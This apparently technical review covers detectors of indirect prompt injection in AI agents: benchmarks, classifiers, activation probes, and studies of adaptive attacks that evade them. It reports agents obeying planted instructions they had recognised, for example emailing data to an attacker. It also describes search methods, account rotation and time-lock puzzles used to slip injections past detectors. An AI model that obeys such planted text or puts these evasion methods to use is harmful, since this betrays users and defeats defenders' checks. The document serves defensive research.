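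Simple changes to the format of a tool output can reduce false alarms. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many injections. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text, and labelling τ-bench's outputs as tool results cut its false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. But neither change improved detection much at a 1% false-positive rate.

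All the attacks in Liu's study are fixed texts from public benchmarks, so an attacker who tailors text to the detector would probably evade it more often. Liu, the sole author, used an AI assistant to write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper. An independent rerun of the public code would be worthwhile because so much depends on a few clean outputs.

### Injections from a live browser agent

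Invented attacks may differ from the ones agents encounter. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark mostly from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. It contains 38,675 pairs of pages, 32,187 of them with injections from live websites. To protect privacy, they rewrote the page around each injection but left the injection unchanged. The two pages in each pair differ only in that one has no injection, so a detector can't score well by recognising suspicious topics or layouts.

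The collection process also shows the base-rate problem in practice. A classifier in the live agent flagged about 603,000 of the 1.09 million distinct candidate pages, and a search for suspicious phrases supplied most of the rest. Three language models then voted twice each on every page, and only 58,036 pages (5.3%) received the required four of six votes. Even if every confirmed page had come from the classifier, about nine in ten of its flags would have been wrong by this standard. The developers may have set the classifier to flag anything doubtful, and the voting models can also make mistakes.

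The BrowseSafe paper tested 16 models as detectors, 15 of them general-purpose, and also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on separate pairs from the same benchmark. Each detector read the pages in three text formats: HTML, Markdown (a simplified plain-text version) and the accessibility tree (an outline of the page made for screen readers). F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, on a scale up to 100.

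| Detector | F1, HTML | False alarms, HTML | False alarms, Markdown | False alarms, accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 | 1.4% | 7.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 | 14.3% | 15.1% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 | 21.0% | 21.2% | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.2 | 25.3% | 21.0% | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 | 66.9% | 68.7% | 71.1% |
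| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 1.4% | 6.5% | 4.7% |

The best prompted model, GPT-6 Astra, caught about 97% of the injected HTML pages but also flagged one in seven clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80% and raised far fewer false alarms. F1 scores on this test overstate how well a detector would work on the web, because half the test pages contain injections. Almost no real web pages do, so nearly all of Astra's alarms there would be false.

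The wording of the question probably affects these rates a good deal. When the researchers built the benchmark, they apparently also had Sonnet 5 check the clean pages, and they kept only those it judged harmless. With the detection prompt, Sonnet 5 then flagged between a fifth and a quarter or more of those same pages.

BrowseSafe-Guard has only 0.8 billion parameters. Its training loss adds a penalty unless the injected page scores higher than its clean counterpart by at least a set margin, which pushes the model to base its score on the injection itself. At a stricter threshold that gives about 1% false alarms, its F1 scores imply that it caught about 97% of injections in HTML and 83% to 84% in the other two formats. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models.

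PIGuard's record on BIPIA is a reason to be cautious about BrowseSafe-Guard's results. BrowseSafe-Guard's training and test pages came from the same collection and went through the same rewriting, and none of its published results are on AgentDojo or τ-bench. The benchmark it was tested on also leaves out any injection that both the live agent's filters and the voting models missed. About 96% of the benchmark's injections are openly worded as instructions, so the results are little evidence of how well BrowseSafe-Guard detects injections disguised as part of the user's task.

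Chen, Zhang and colleagues also asked 15 of the models to carry out a task on each injected page. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that injection when asked to look for one. A separate detection step can therefore help even if it uses the same model as the agent. However, the study may overcount followed injections, because another language model judged whether they had been followed. On 19.7% of pages, this judge found that Sonnet 5 had followed an injection it had flagged. In a different test, where a program checked whether the attacker's goal had been met, unrevised injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 2.1% of tasks.

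That test also let the attacker revise each injection after a failure, for up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks. Against an unprotected Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agent, the attack success rate rose from 4.0% with the original injections to 93.6% with revisions. The researchers then had BrowseSafe-Guard screen every page before the agent read it.

| | Without detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
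| Original injection succeeds | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, but nearly all the successful revisions got past it. It raised the average number of attempts from about 10 to 17, counting each failed search as 64 attempts. That delay may help against an attacker who can test each version only once or twice. With the detector in place, users also got nearly seven fewer ordinary tasks done in every hundred.

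## Detectors that read the model's internal state

In the browser-agent tests, models often followed injections that the same models flagged when asked to look for them. A model may therefore have the information needed to spot an injection even when that information doesn't affect its behavior. Several research groups have tried to read this information directly as the model processes its input, before it writes anything.

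### Activations, attention heads and probes

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token. These numbers, called activations, represent the token and information from the text before it. Detectors usually read the last token's activations, because the model uses them to choose the next token.

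Attention heads carry information from one token to another. Each layer has many heads, and each head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens so far. A program can therefore measure how much of the last token's attention goes to the user's request and how much to an email the agent has fetched.

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads activations. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

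score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b, and leaves the model unchanged. A probe this simple can succeed only if the activations contain the information in a fairly direct form, but its success doesn't show that the model uses the information.

### What four methods measure

Attention Tracker measures the loss of attention to the user's instruction. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, found that in some heads the last token attends mainly to the instruction when the data is clean, but shifts to the injected text under attack. To find these heads, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and made an attacked copy of each by adding a basic order to ignore the instruction. They kept a head only if its average attention to the instruction passed this test, where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation:

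μ(clean) − 4σ(clean) > μ(attacked) + 4σ(attacked)

In Llama 3 8B, about 0.3% of the heads passed. The detector then averages a focus score over them. In the published code, according to Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, the score for each head is:

focus = attention to instruction / (attention to instruction + attention to data)

Suppose a head gives 0.60 of its attention to the user's question about the networking event and 0.15 to a clean calendar entry, so its focus is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.8. If an injection changes these to 0.20 and 0.60, the focus falls to 0.25. The detector flags inputs with a low average focus.

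PIShield checks a model's activations for a sign that the data contains an instruction. To build it, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 clean texts and made 10,000 injected ones by inserting instructions. They recorded the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained a linear classifier on each layer to separate clean texts from injected ones, and kept the layer that did best on held-out texts. On average, PIShield flagged 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of injected ones, and each check took about 0.03 seconds.

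None of the clean texts used to test PIShield were tool outputs from an agent, so these tests don't measure its false-alarm rate inside an agent. Like most text classifiers, PIShield doesn't receive the user's request. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate instructions in the data may cause false alarms.

Exposure probes detect whether an agent has just read an injection. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters on AgentDojo. They labelled each step by whether the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of what the model did next. They trained linear probes on eight combinations of task setting, attack template and system prompt, then tested them on 16 combinations in which all three were new.

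The probes' AUROC (called AUC in the perplexity study) was between 0.934 and 0.979. Here it is the chance that an injected input scores higher than a clean one. Dong and colleagues report results from the layer of each model that did best on the test data, which makes the figures slightly optimistic.

PVDetector measures conflict with an agent's stated purpose. Its designers, Wang and colleagues, give the example of an agent whose system prompt restricts it to recipes. They pair requests that break the rule, such as one for a reason to recycle, with requests that respect it, such as one for a cake recipe. About 30 pairs are enough, and none has to contain an attack. For each layer, they average the difference in the last token's activations:

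v = average of (activations for the forbidden request − activations for the allowed request)

The detector scores a new input by how far its activations point in the direction v. Translating v into words for Llama 3.1 8B gave top results that included "sorry", "unable", "irrelevant" and "outside", so the direction may partly represent the start of a refusal. Attacks scored lower than plain forbidden requests, but in the later layers they still scored well above allowed requests. The detector reportedly missed under 1% of attacks.

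This approach is well suited to detecting a customer who tries to talk a shop's agent into a forbidden refund. It seems much less suited to detecting the calendar attack, because sending email is part of an office agent's purpose and the email conflicts only with this user's request.

### Present, registered, obeyed

In the calendar example, the injection is *present* once the agent has fetched the entry, which anyone can confirm by reading the tool result. The model *registers* the injection if its activations or written reasoning distinguish the entry from a clean one, and *obeys* it if it calls the mail tool. These conditions are easy to confuse, but an injection can be present without being registered, or registered without being obeyed, so a detector trained to identify one may do badly at identifying another.

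Dong and colleagues studied how Qwen3-8B, a small model from April 2025, goes from registering an injection to obeying it. They used GPT-5.4 to read the model's reasoning and action in each of 634 turns where the probe had correctly flagged an injection.

| What the model did | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not discuss the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
| Recognised the risk but took no effective defensive action | 298 | 47.0% |
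| Recognised the risk and acted safely | 140 | 22.1% |

The model mentioned the risk in 438 turns and failed to act on it in about two thirds of them. In one run that Dong and colleagues show, the model reasoned only about which French restaurant to recommend, then emailed that reasoning to the attacker's address.

The 47.0% isn't an attack success rate. The judge saw one turn at a time, and even in runs where the attack failed, it labeled fewer than half of the turns "safe". The turns also come from two of the hardest settings, so a newer model might show a much smaller gap.

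Dong and colleagues also trained probes on different labels. On Qwen3-8B, probes for whether an injection had just appeared scored 0.959 to 0.976 across tests, while probes for whether the attack would eventually succeed scored 0.825 to 0.891. This gap is unsurprising, since the model's actions several steps later may not yet be determined. According to Gupta and Tembey, *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper difference between the two kinds of probe. A probe for the presence of an injection separated injected from clean inputs perfectly but scored only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would succeed, compared with 0.953 for a probe trained on success.

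Studies disagree about where the signal comes from. Zou and colleagues found no layer with a useful signal in a version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training, and concluded that learning to follow instructions creates the signal. Dong and colleagues found it in two Qwen models that had been pre-trained but not instruction-trained, with scores of 0.964 and 0.945. They suggest that later training often fails to connect the signal to the model's actions. The two studies used different models and training texts, so either finding may be specific to its set-up.

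A defender can also try to make that connection from outside. When the probe flags a tool result, Dong and colleagues' defence starts the model's reasoning with a few sentences saying that it has read untrusted content and must keep to the user's task. They compared this with adding the sentences at every step. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
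|---|---|---|
| No added reasoning | 47.2% | 65.6% |
| Added at every step | 3.6% | 54.3% |
| Added when the probe flags | 2.9% | 69.1% |

The added sentences provide nearly all the protection, and the probe keeps them out of steps where they would interfere. A false alarm does less harm here than with a detector that drops the tool result or stops the task, because the agent can keep working.

### Five methods on successful and failed attacks

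A detector's average score can hide which attacks it catches. Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, compared five detection methods on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They gave each model 2,000 attacks and compared the detection scores with those for 1,000 benign texts in the same prompt format. Language-model judges rated 800 of the attacks on Qwen and 569 of those on Gemma as successful.

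Two of the methods were the exposure probe and a version of the role probes that measured resemblance to the system prompt. Another was the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words the model might go on to use. Here it was used to find attack-related words. It also used the first words of the model's reply as input, so it couldn't have prevented the reply from starting. The table shows the AUROC for separating successful attacks and failed attacks from the same benign texts.

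| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

On Qwen, Attention Tracker and PIShield had almost the same overall AUROC (0.794 and 0.793), but Attention Tracker did far better on attacks that worked, and PIShield did far better on attacks that failed. The overall score averages the results for both kinds of attack, weighted by the number of each. If a model resists 99% of attacks, the overall score on that model almost entirely measures how well the detector catches attacks that would have done no harm.

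Gupta and Tembey's explanation is that obvious injections are easy for a presence detector to flag and easy for the model to reject. If so, the detector and the model tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose an agent obeys 5% of injections and a detector catches 90% of all injections. If detection were independent of whether the agent obeys, 0.5% of injections would evade the detector and succeed. If the detector catches only 60% of the injections the agent would obey, 2% evade it and succeed, four times as many.

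The explanation doesn't fit the exposure probe well. Like PIShield, it is a linear probe on the last token, and its training labels record only whether an injection is present, yet it did better on successful attacks. Gupta and Tembey suggest that it reads a state closer to the model's response, but PIShield reads nearly the same position. The difference may come from the training data, since Gupta and Tembey trained the exposure probe on AgentDojo runs and PIShield on pairs of clean and injected prompts.

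Successful and failed attacks also differ in wording. To get enough successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that ended with a line presenting the injected order as authoritative. These make up 234 of Gemma's 569 successes. The line comes at the end of the untrusted text, close to where Attention Tracker takes its reading, so its position alone might draw attention. On Qwen, only 53 of the 800 successes came from such replacements, so they can't explain much of the gap there.

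The columns for successful attacks matter most to a developer who wants to stop an agent from acting on an injection. Someone who wants to find out who is planting injections would also care about failed attempts, and PIShield did best on those. Even an AUROC of 0.949 may be too low for blocking tool results automatically. If attack scores and benign scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would catch about half of the successful attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, and one with an AUROC of 0.691 would catch about 5%. Gupta and Tembey set no thresholds, so the actual rates are unknown.

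Attention Tracker's lead may also disappear in a working agent. The test used single prompts with clear labels for the task and the external content, and the models had no tools. In research sponsored by the security company HiddenLayer, Kawasaki and Lee tried Attention Tracker on AgentDojo with five older open models and got an average AUROC of 0.57, little better than guessing. That figure is rough because they had only 51 samples, but Attention Tracker also did poorly in the PIShield tests, where it flagged 98% to 99% of clean texts in two collections of long documents.

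Kawasaki and Lee found one likely cause in their smallest model. On AgentDojo, about 42% of its attention heads attended *more* to the user's instruction under attack, and Attention Tracker's selection rule discards all such heads. Kawasaki and Lee's alternative gives every head a positive or negative weight. It reached 0.94 after training on AgentDojo examples, but only 0.62 after training on the kind of synthetic sentences Hung and colleagues used. A developer would therefore need labelled examples from an agent much like their own.

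### What a probe may have learned instead

A probe, like a trained text classifier, may learn to detect some other difference between clean and injected texts, such as their source dataset, their length or the position of the attack.

Gupta and Tembey cite two papers that found such shortcuts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) showed that activation probes can rely on which dataset an example comes from, and that they do much worse on a dataset left out of their training. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) found that length, position or visual appearance could explain a near-perfect score for a probe on computer-use agents. Similarly, Kawasaki and Lee report that a linear classifier on last-layer activations averaged about 0.94 on new examples from its training dataset, but 0.58 on other datasets.

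Dong and colleagues reply that shortcuts are mainly a problem with small training sets. Li and colleagues' case study used 80 agent runs, whereas Dong and colleagues trained each probe on at least 25,000 steps. The gap between training and test scores narrowed as they added training data. Their Qwen3-8B probe also reached 0.965 on steps from two other benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDyn, which is good evidence that it had learned more than how to recognize one dataset.

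It doesn't rule out shortcuts that the benchmarks share. For example, an injected tool result is usually longer than the clean version, whatever the task. The new attacks in Dong and colleagues' strictest test also partly overlapped with the training attacks. One of the two training templates was an existing template with a few sentences added in front. The four test attacks included that existing template and a version of it with a list of tool calls inserted.

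The probes may also detect instructions in general rather than injections specifically. Dong and colleagues asked each model about 128 possible descriptions of its situation and checked which answers rose and fell with the probe's score. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond." The statement that a prompt-injection risk was present did not rank first for any of the eight models. These are only correlations, but a probe that responds to any directive would also flag the README the user wants the agent to follow. Some of AgentDyn's tasks involve such instructions, so the score of 0.965 is somewhat reassuring, but Dong and colleagues don't report AgentDyn's results separately.

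A more direct test would pair each injection with a harmless instruction of the same length in the same place and check whether the probe still told them apart. Gupta and Tembey's benign texts share the attacks' prompt format but not their content, so their comparison is also inconclusive.

### Access to the weights

All of these methods need white-box access to the model. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that usually only the developer of a closed model can see its attention scores. A company that builds its agent on such a model therefore usually can't run Attention Tracker, and depends on the provider to offer something similar. Dong and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have built activation-based classifiers, but to detect harmful requests.

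Even for a defender who has the model's weights, reading attention can take a lot of memory. Fast inference software avoids storing the full table of how much each token attends to every other. When Kawasaki and Lee stored it, peak memory for an input of 2,048 tokens rose from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, compared with 2.2 gigabytes for a classifier that reads activations. The table grows with the square of the input's length. They point out that the detector uses only the last token's row, so better software could avoid most of this memory use.

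A developer without access to the agent's weights can have a second, open model read the same text. PIShield works this way by default. Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the recorded runs of other models, and a probe on Qwen3-8B detected injections in them about as well as each model's own probe did. All of those models were open, but the method needs only the text of the run, so it should also work for closed ones.

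A second model's activations can provide evidence that an injection is present, but they can't show whether the agent will obey it, because the second model may react differently from the agent, as in known-answer detection.

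## Whether detection holds against an attacker who adapts

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks written without the detector in mind. Researchers call an attacker who expects a detector and prepares for it adaptive, though He and colleagues point out that the word has two meanings. It can mean that the attacker knows how the defence works, or that the attacker queries the target repeatedly and revises the text after each failure. Defenders can keep the detector's design secret to hinder attackers who rely on knowing it, and limit queries to hinder those who rely on repeated attempts, but neither measure hinders both kinds.

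### Why a detector may not be a security boundary

A security boundary is a control that holds whatever an attacker sends. If a bank's software cannot make payments above £1,000, for example, no message to its agent can cause a larger one. A detector with score s and threshold t meets this standard only if:

s(x) ≥ t for every text x that an attacker could plant and that would hijack the agent

The argument that detectors can't meet it has three premises.

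1. The attacker can learn how the detector responds to a text.
2. At an affordable cost, a search can find text that works on the agent and gets past the detector.
3. Such text exists, because some wording that steers an agent also occurs in harmless documents.

If such text exists, the detector already fails the strict test. How much that failure matters in practice depends on the attacker's access and how hard the text is to find.

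### Twelve defences under attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences. Six try to detect attacks, and the other six add protective wording to the prompt or retrain the model. For each defence, the researchers used whichever of gradient-guided search, reinforcement learning or genetic search they thought most likely to succeed. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

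Four of the detectors are classifiers that read the text. The researchers attacked these with genetic search on 80 AgentDojo task pairs, with up to 800 tries per pair. After each try, the search received the detector's verdict and confidence score. The table also includes MELON, which runs the agent again with a neutral request in place of the user's and flags the tool result if the agent makes any of the same tool calls. The last column is for GPT-5 Mini, and the others are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

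| Detector | AgentDojo's fixed template | Adaptive search | Median tries when successful | Ordinary tasks completed | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |

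The paper's text puts PromptGuard, Protect AI and Model Armor all above 90%, which slightly overstates two of the results.

PromptGuard and Model Armor did little even against the fixed template, so they would hardly have protected this agent from someone who copied a public attack. The high attack success rates against them under adaptive search are therefore weak evidence of how much adaptation helps an attacker. PIGuard and MELON are better tests because both stopped the template completely but let most of the adapted attacks through.

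PIGuard was the most resistant of the five, but with it in place, the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed fell from 74% to 39%. This drop is more consistent with Liu's estimate of the harm from PIGuard's false alarms than with the small loss in the AgentWatcher experiments.

On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded more often with the Protect AI detector than with no detector. This probably doesn't mean the detector helped the attacker. The researchers left out injection tasks that Protect AI made impossible, so the two success rates cover different tasks, and results vary from one search to the next.

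People did better than the search. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the participants, since up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75% of them.

The competition's success rates per submission are a poor measure of how well the detectors work. With PromptGuard, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. A filter is unlikely to make an agent easier to hijack, so the difference probably comes from who attempted each version and how much practice they had.

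### How much the attacker's access mattered

Tests against the detector MELON give the clearest evidence of how much an attacker gains from knowing the defense. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search succeeded on 76% of task pairs through repeated tries alone, even though the attacker model did not know that MELON existed. Giving the attacker model a full description of MELON raised the rate to 95%.

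*The Attacker Moves Second* did not test the four classifiers against an attacker who couldn't see their confidence scores. A score gives an attacker much more information than a plain verdict, because it shows whether a failed text came closer to passing. Someone who plants an email in a stranger's inbox may see neither. The success rates of about 90% therefore apply to a well-informed attacker, and an outsider's rate could be much lower.

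But many attackers can get this access. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are openly available, so an attacker can run a private copy and read its scores. The attacker can also use the copy to screen texts for a practice agent built on the same commercial model as the target.

In the test of DataSentinel, the attacker model's reward depended partly on how likely DataSentinel's second model was to repeat the secret key, a probability that an outsider wouldn't normally see. The attacks made the main model do spam detection instead of sentiment analysis, or the reverse, with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Keeping the key secret didn't prevent this, because DataSentinel accepts any text that doesn't stop the second model from repeating the key. But the experiment covered only two closely related classification tasks, and DataSentinel's developers had already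 found that it struggles when the attacker's task resembles the user's.

### Eight defences and an attacker with full access

Seven months earlier, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had tested an attacker with even more access. This attacker had the exact prompts and the weights of both the agent and the defences, and used gradient-guided search on 100 cases from InjecAgent. The agents were built on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of the eight defences.

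Three of the eight were detectors. A fine-tuned classifier from Protect AI caught 61% of the plain injections but only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent. A general language model asked to spot injections caught 34% of the plain ones on the Vicuna agent and 0% of the adapted ones.

Zhan and colleagues also tested the perplexity filter on strings from a gradient-guided search that was not optimized to evade it, which provides a useful control. The filter caught 65% of these strings. The table shows how often each kind of string hijacked the agent with the filter in place.

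| Agent | Search ignored the filter | Search took the filter into account |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |

Both searches had access to the agent's weights, so most of this gap is probably due to adaptation.

The effect of adaptation is harder to isolate in Zhan and colleagues' results for the Llama agent. Plain injections hijacked it only 9% of the time with no defence, while adapted attacks succeeded over 50% of the time, so the search must have made the text more effective on the agent as well as better at evading the detector. The search targeted only the agent's first action, and it helped much less with the second step of attacks that steal data and then send it somewhere. Zhan and colleagues tested each defence alone and didn't measure false alarms.

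Other detectors have failed when the attacker knew how they worked. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that full-knowledge attacks push the true-positive rates of jailbreak detectors close to zero. Even a detector that reads the model's internal state can fail. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which one such detector, Attention Tracker, missed 69% of the injections in one benchmark, and all of them after a very simple adaptation.

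### Secret detectors, changing detectors and blocked accounts

A developer can make the attacker's work harder by keeping the detector private. When Zhan and colleagues tried each set of adapted strings against the other defences, the strings usually worked best against the defence they had been tuned for. An attack tuned for the wrong detector is therefore likely to be less effective. But secrecy isn't enough on its own, since participants in the 2025 competition succeeded without knowing which defence they faced, or whether there was one.

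Defenders can also update their detectors. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated searches, outside researchers and public reports. A program then generates variants of each attack, and Google uses these to retrain its detectors and revise their instructions. In urgent cases, Google can change a central set of rules, which is faster than retraining a model. A prompt tuned to an old version of a detector may fail against the new one, and the attacker then has to notice the failure and search again.

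This is a reasonable way to run a detector, but its benefit is hard to judge from outside. Gavish says Google runs simulated attacks with and without each improvement, but gives no success rates. The simulated attacks also come from the catalogue of known attacks and their variants, and a large collection of attacks can still cover few strategies, as He and colleagues found when they retrained agents.

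Limits on queries might matter more. Against the five detectors in the table, the median successful search took 20 to 46 tries on Gemini and 45 to 110 on GPT-5 Mini. Making that many tries is easy for a program with its own copy of the system but hard for someone who can only send emails and wait for a stranger's agent to read them.

A defender can also watch for repeated probing. Suppose a provider blocks an account after three flagged texts, and its detector flags 80% of the attacker's tries. The attacker gets about four tries per account (3 / 0.8 = 3.75), so 46 tries take about 12 accounts. Opening that many is hard if each account requires proof of identity, but easy if an email address is enough. Blocking accounts does not stop an attacker who practises on a private copy and contacts the victim once.

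Neither study's attackers faced a defender who blocked them after repeated alarms, so how much such monitoring would reduce the published success rates is unknown. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed ample computing power, to test whether each defence could fail, not how hard it was to break. They argue that a defence doesn't provide real security if a group of processors can overcome it in a day. That is the right standard for a security boundary, but a developer can learn little from it about how many real attackers a detector would deter.

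### Agents with a narrow purpose

PVDetector, which looks for conflict with an agent's stated purpose, held up well against an attacker with full knowledge in its developers' own test. Wang and colleagues ran a gradient-guided search that tried to make the agent comply while keeping PVDetector's score low. PVDetector caught all 50 off-topic requests. As the search put more weight on evading the detector, the attack's success rate fell below 5%.

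The agent's narrow purpose could explain this result. To get a recipe agent to discuss something else, an attack prompt has to convey the forbidden topic, which is also what the detector measures. Removing the topic to avoid detection may also remove the request, in which case few prompts, if any, would both pass the detector and steer the agent.

The evidence is thin, however. Even if PVDetector missed 5% of such attacks, it would catch all 50 about 8% of the time. The requests were off-topic questions that a user might type, rather than instructions hidden in a tool result. The search was also guided by gradients, and Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable and recommend searching with readable text instead.

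An office agent's broad purpose offers the defender much less to work with, because an attacker's request can look like ordinary work.

### Text that looks harmless because it sometimes is

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that this overlap is unavoidable. They use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. Whether an action is appropriate depends on who asks for it, who receives the result, whose data it involves, what kind of action it is, and what authorizes it.

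An email might ask for a travel refund and claim that the head of department has approved it. The agent should process the refund if the claim is true, but the same sentence is an attack if it is false. An agent that accepts such claims will accept some false ones, but rejecting them will block legitimate refunds. The attacker can also combine accurate facts with an invented reason to act, for instance that an important client will leave unless the agent confirms a meeting at once.

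Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian call this an informal argument that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. The argument holds only if the agent can't check the claim. If the agent can look up approvals in a system the attacker can't write to, it can tell the two emails apart, though a detector that reads only the email still can't. The argument also doesn't establish how many attacks or legitimate requests are affected.

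Their experiment with classifiers supports the general point less strongly than it appears to, because the clause that the classifiers missed hardly affected the agent. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed only in that clause. In one version it falsely claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to reply, and in the other it said only that an automated reply would be fine. Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 could barely tell the versions apart, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59. When the user had asked only for a summary, an agent based on Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of those without it.

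Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian provide better evidence that such text can work. In a separate test, they built an automatic search that varied the false context around a request to an email assistant. The search succeeded 96.7% of the time, compared with under 1% for fixed attacks.

Software documentation creates the same difficulty. In *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), rule-based scanners raised too many false alarms on installation files, which normally contain commands, file paths and web addresses. Language models used as detectors raised fewer false alarms but missed most of the malicious instructions. The models tested (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7) are old and the detection prompt was minimal, so a current model with a better prompt would probably catch more. But it still may not be able to tell from the file alone whether the project's real developers wrote a plausible installation step.

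### What the theorems on filtering assume

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, make a stronger claim and prove it. They show that for some language models, no fast filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their main theorem relies on these assumptions:

1. There are many different harmless prompts, so the choice among them can carry hidden information.
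2. Time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to create, but solving it takes a set amount of computation with no shortcut.
3. The filter runs much faster than the model and can't read the model's weights when it is in use.
4. The model is one that the proof constructs for the purpose.

In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful instruction inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter doesn't have enough time to solve it and can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one without the solution.

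Two further theorems cover filters that can run for any polynomial amount of time, including filters slower than the model, but they assume that the model either shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker can use. Another theorem, about filters that check outputs, shows that for any model there is a similar one whose outputs are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original model's outputs.

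These theorems prove that such models exist, but not that any commercial model is one. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their models behave in contrived ways, but argue that contrived flaws have led to real attacks before. Their example is a seemingly artificial weakness in Ethereum contracts that cost more than $60 million in 2016.

The results also concern harmful answers from a model that its users don't trust, which is a different problem from injection. An agent's developer usually trusts the model and worries about the text it reads. The developer can use the same model as the detector, which costs more but makes the main theorem inapplicable. Ball and colleagues object that a filter as capable as the model would itself need to be made safe. This objection is weaker here, since the developer already relies on that model to run the agent. The main theorem also doesn't apply to detectors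 that read the agent's activations, because it covers only filters without access to the model's internals.

Using a very small detector with a much larger agent calls for caution, because an attacker may be able to write the instruction in a form that the agent can understand but the detector can't.

### What detectors are still good for

Defenders can accept nearly all of this and still want a detector. Few people would turn off their spam filter, even though spam filters have never been a security boundary. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a useful but limited layer, because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks.

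Many injections are unsophisticated. Most of those that researchers have found on public websites come from the site's own operator and show little sign of testing. A detector can stop an attacker who merely copies a published prompt. PIGuard, for example, stopped every attack that used AgentDojo's public template. Detectors also slow skilled attackers. With PIGuard in place, the median successful search on Gemini took 46 tries instead of 13, and on 29% of task pairs the search found no working attack in 800 tries. The small detector that Chen and colleagues trained for browser agents similarly delayed adaptive attackers but seldom stopped them.

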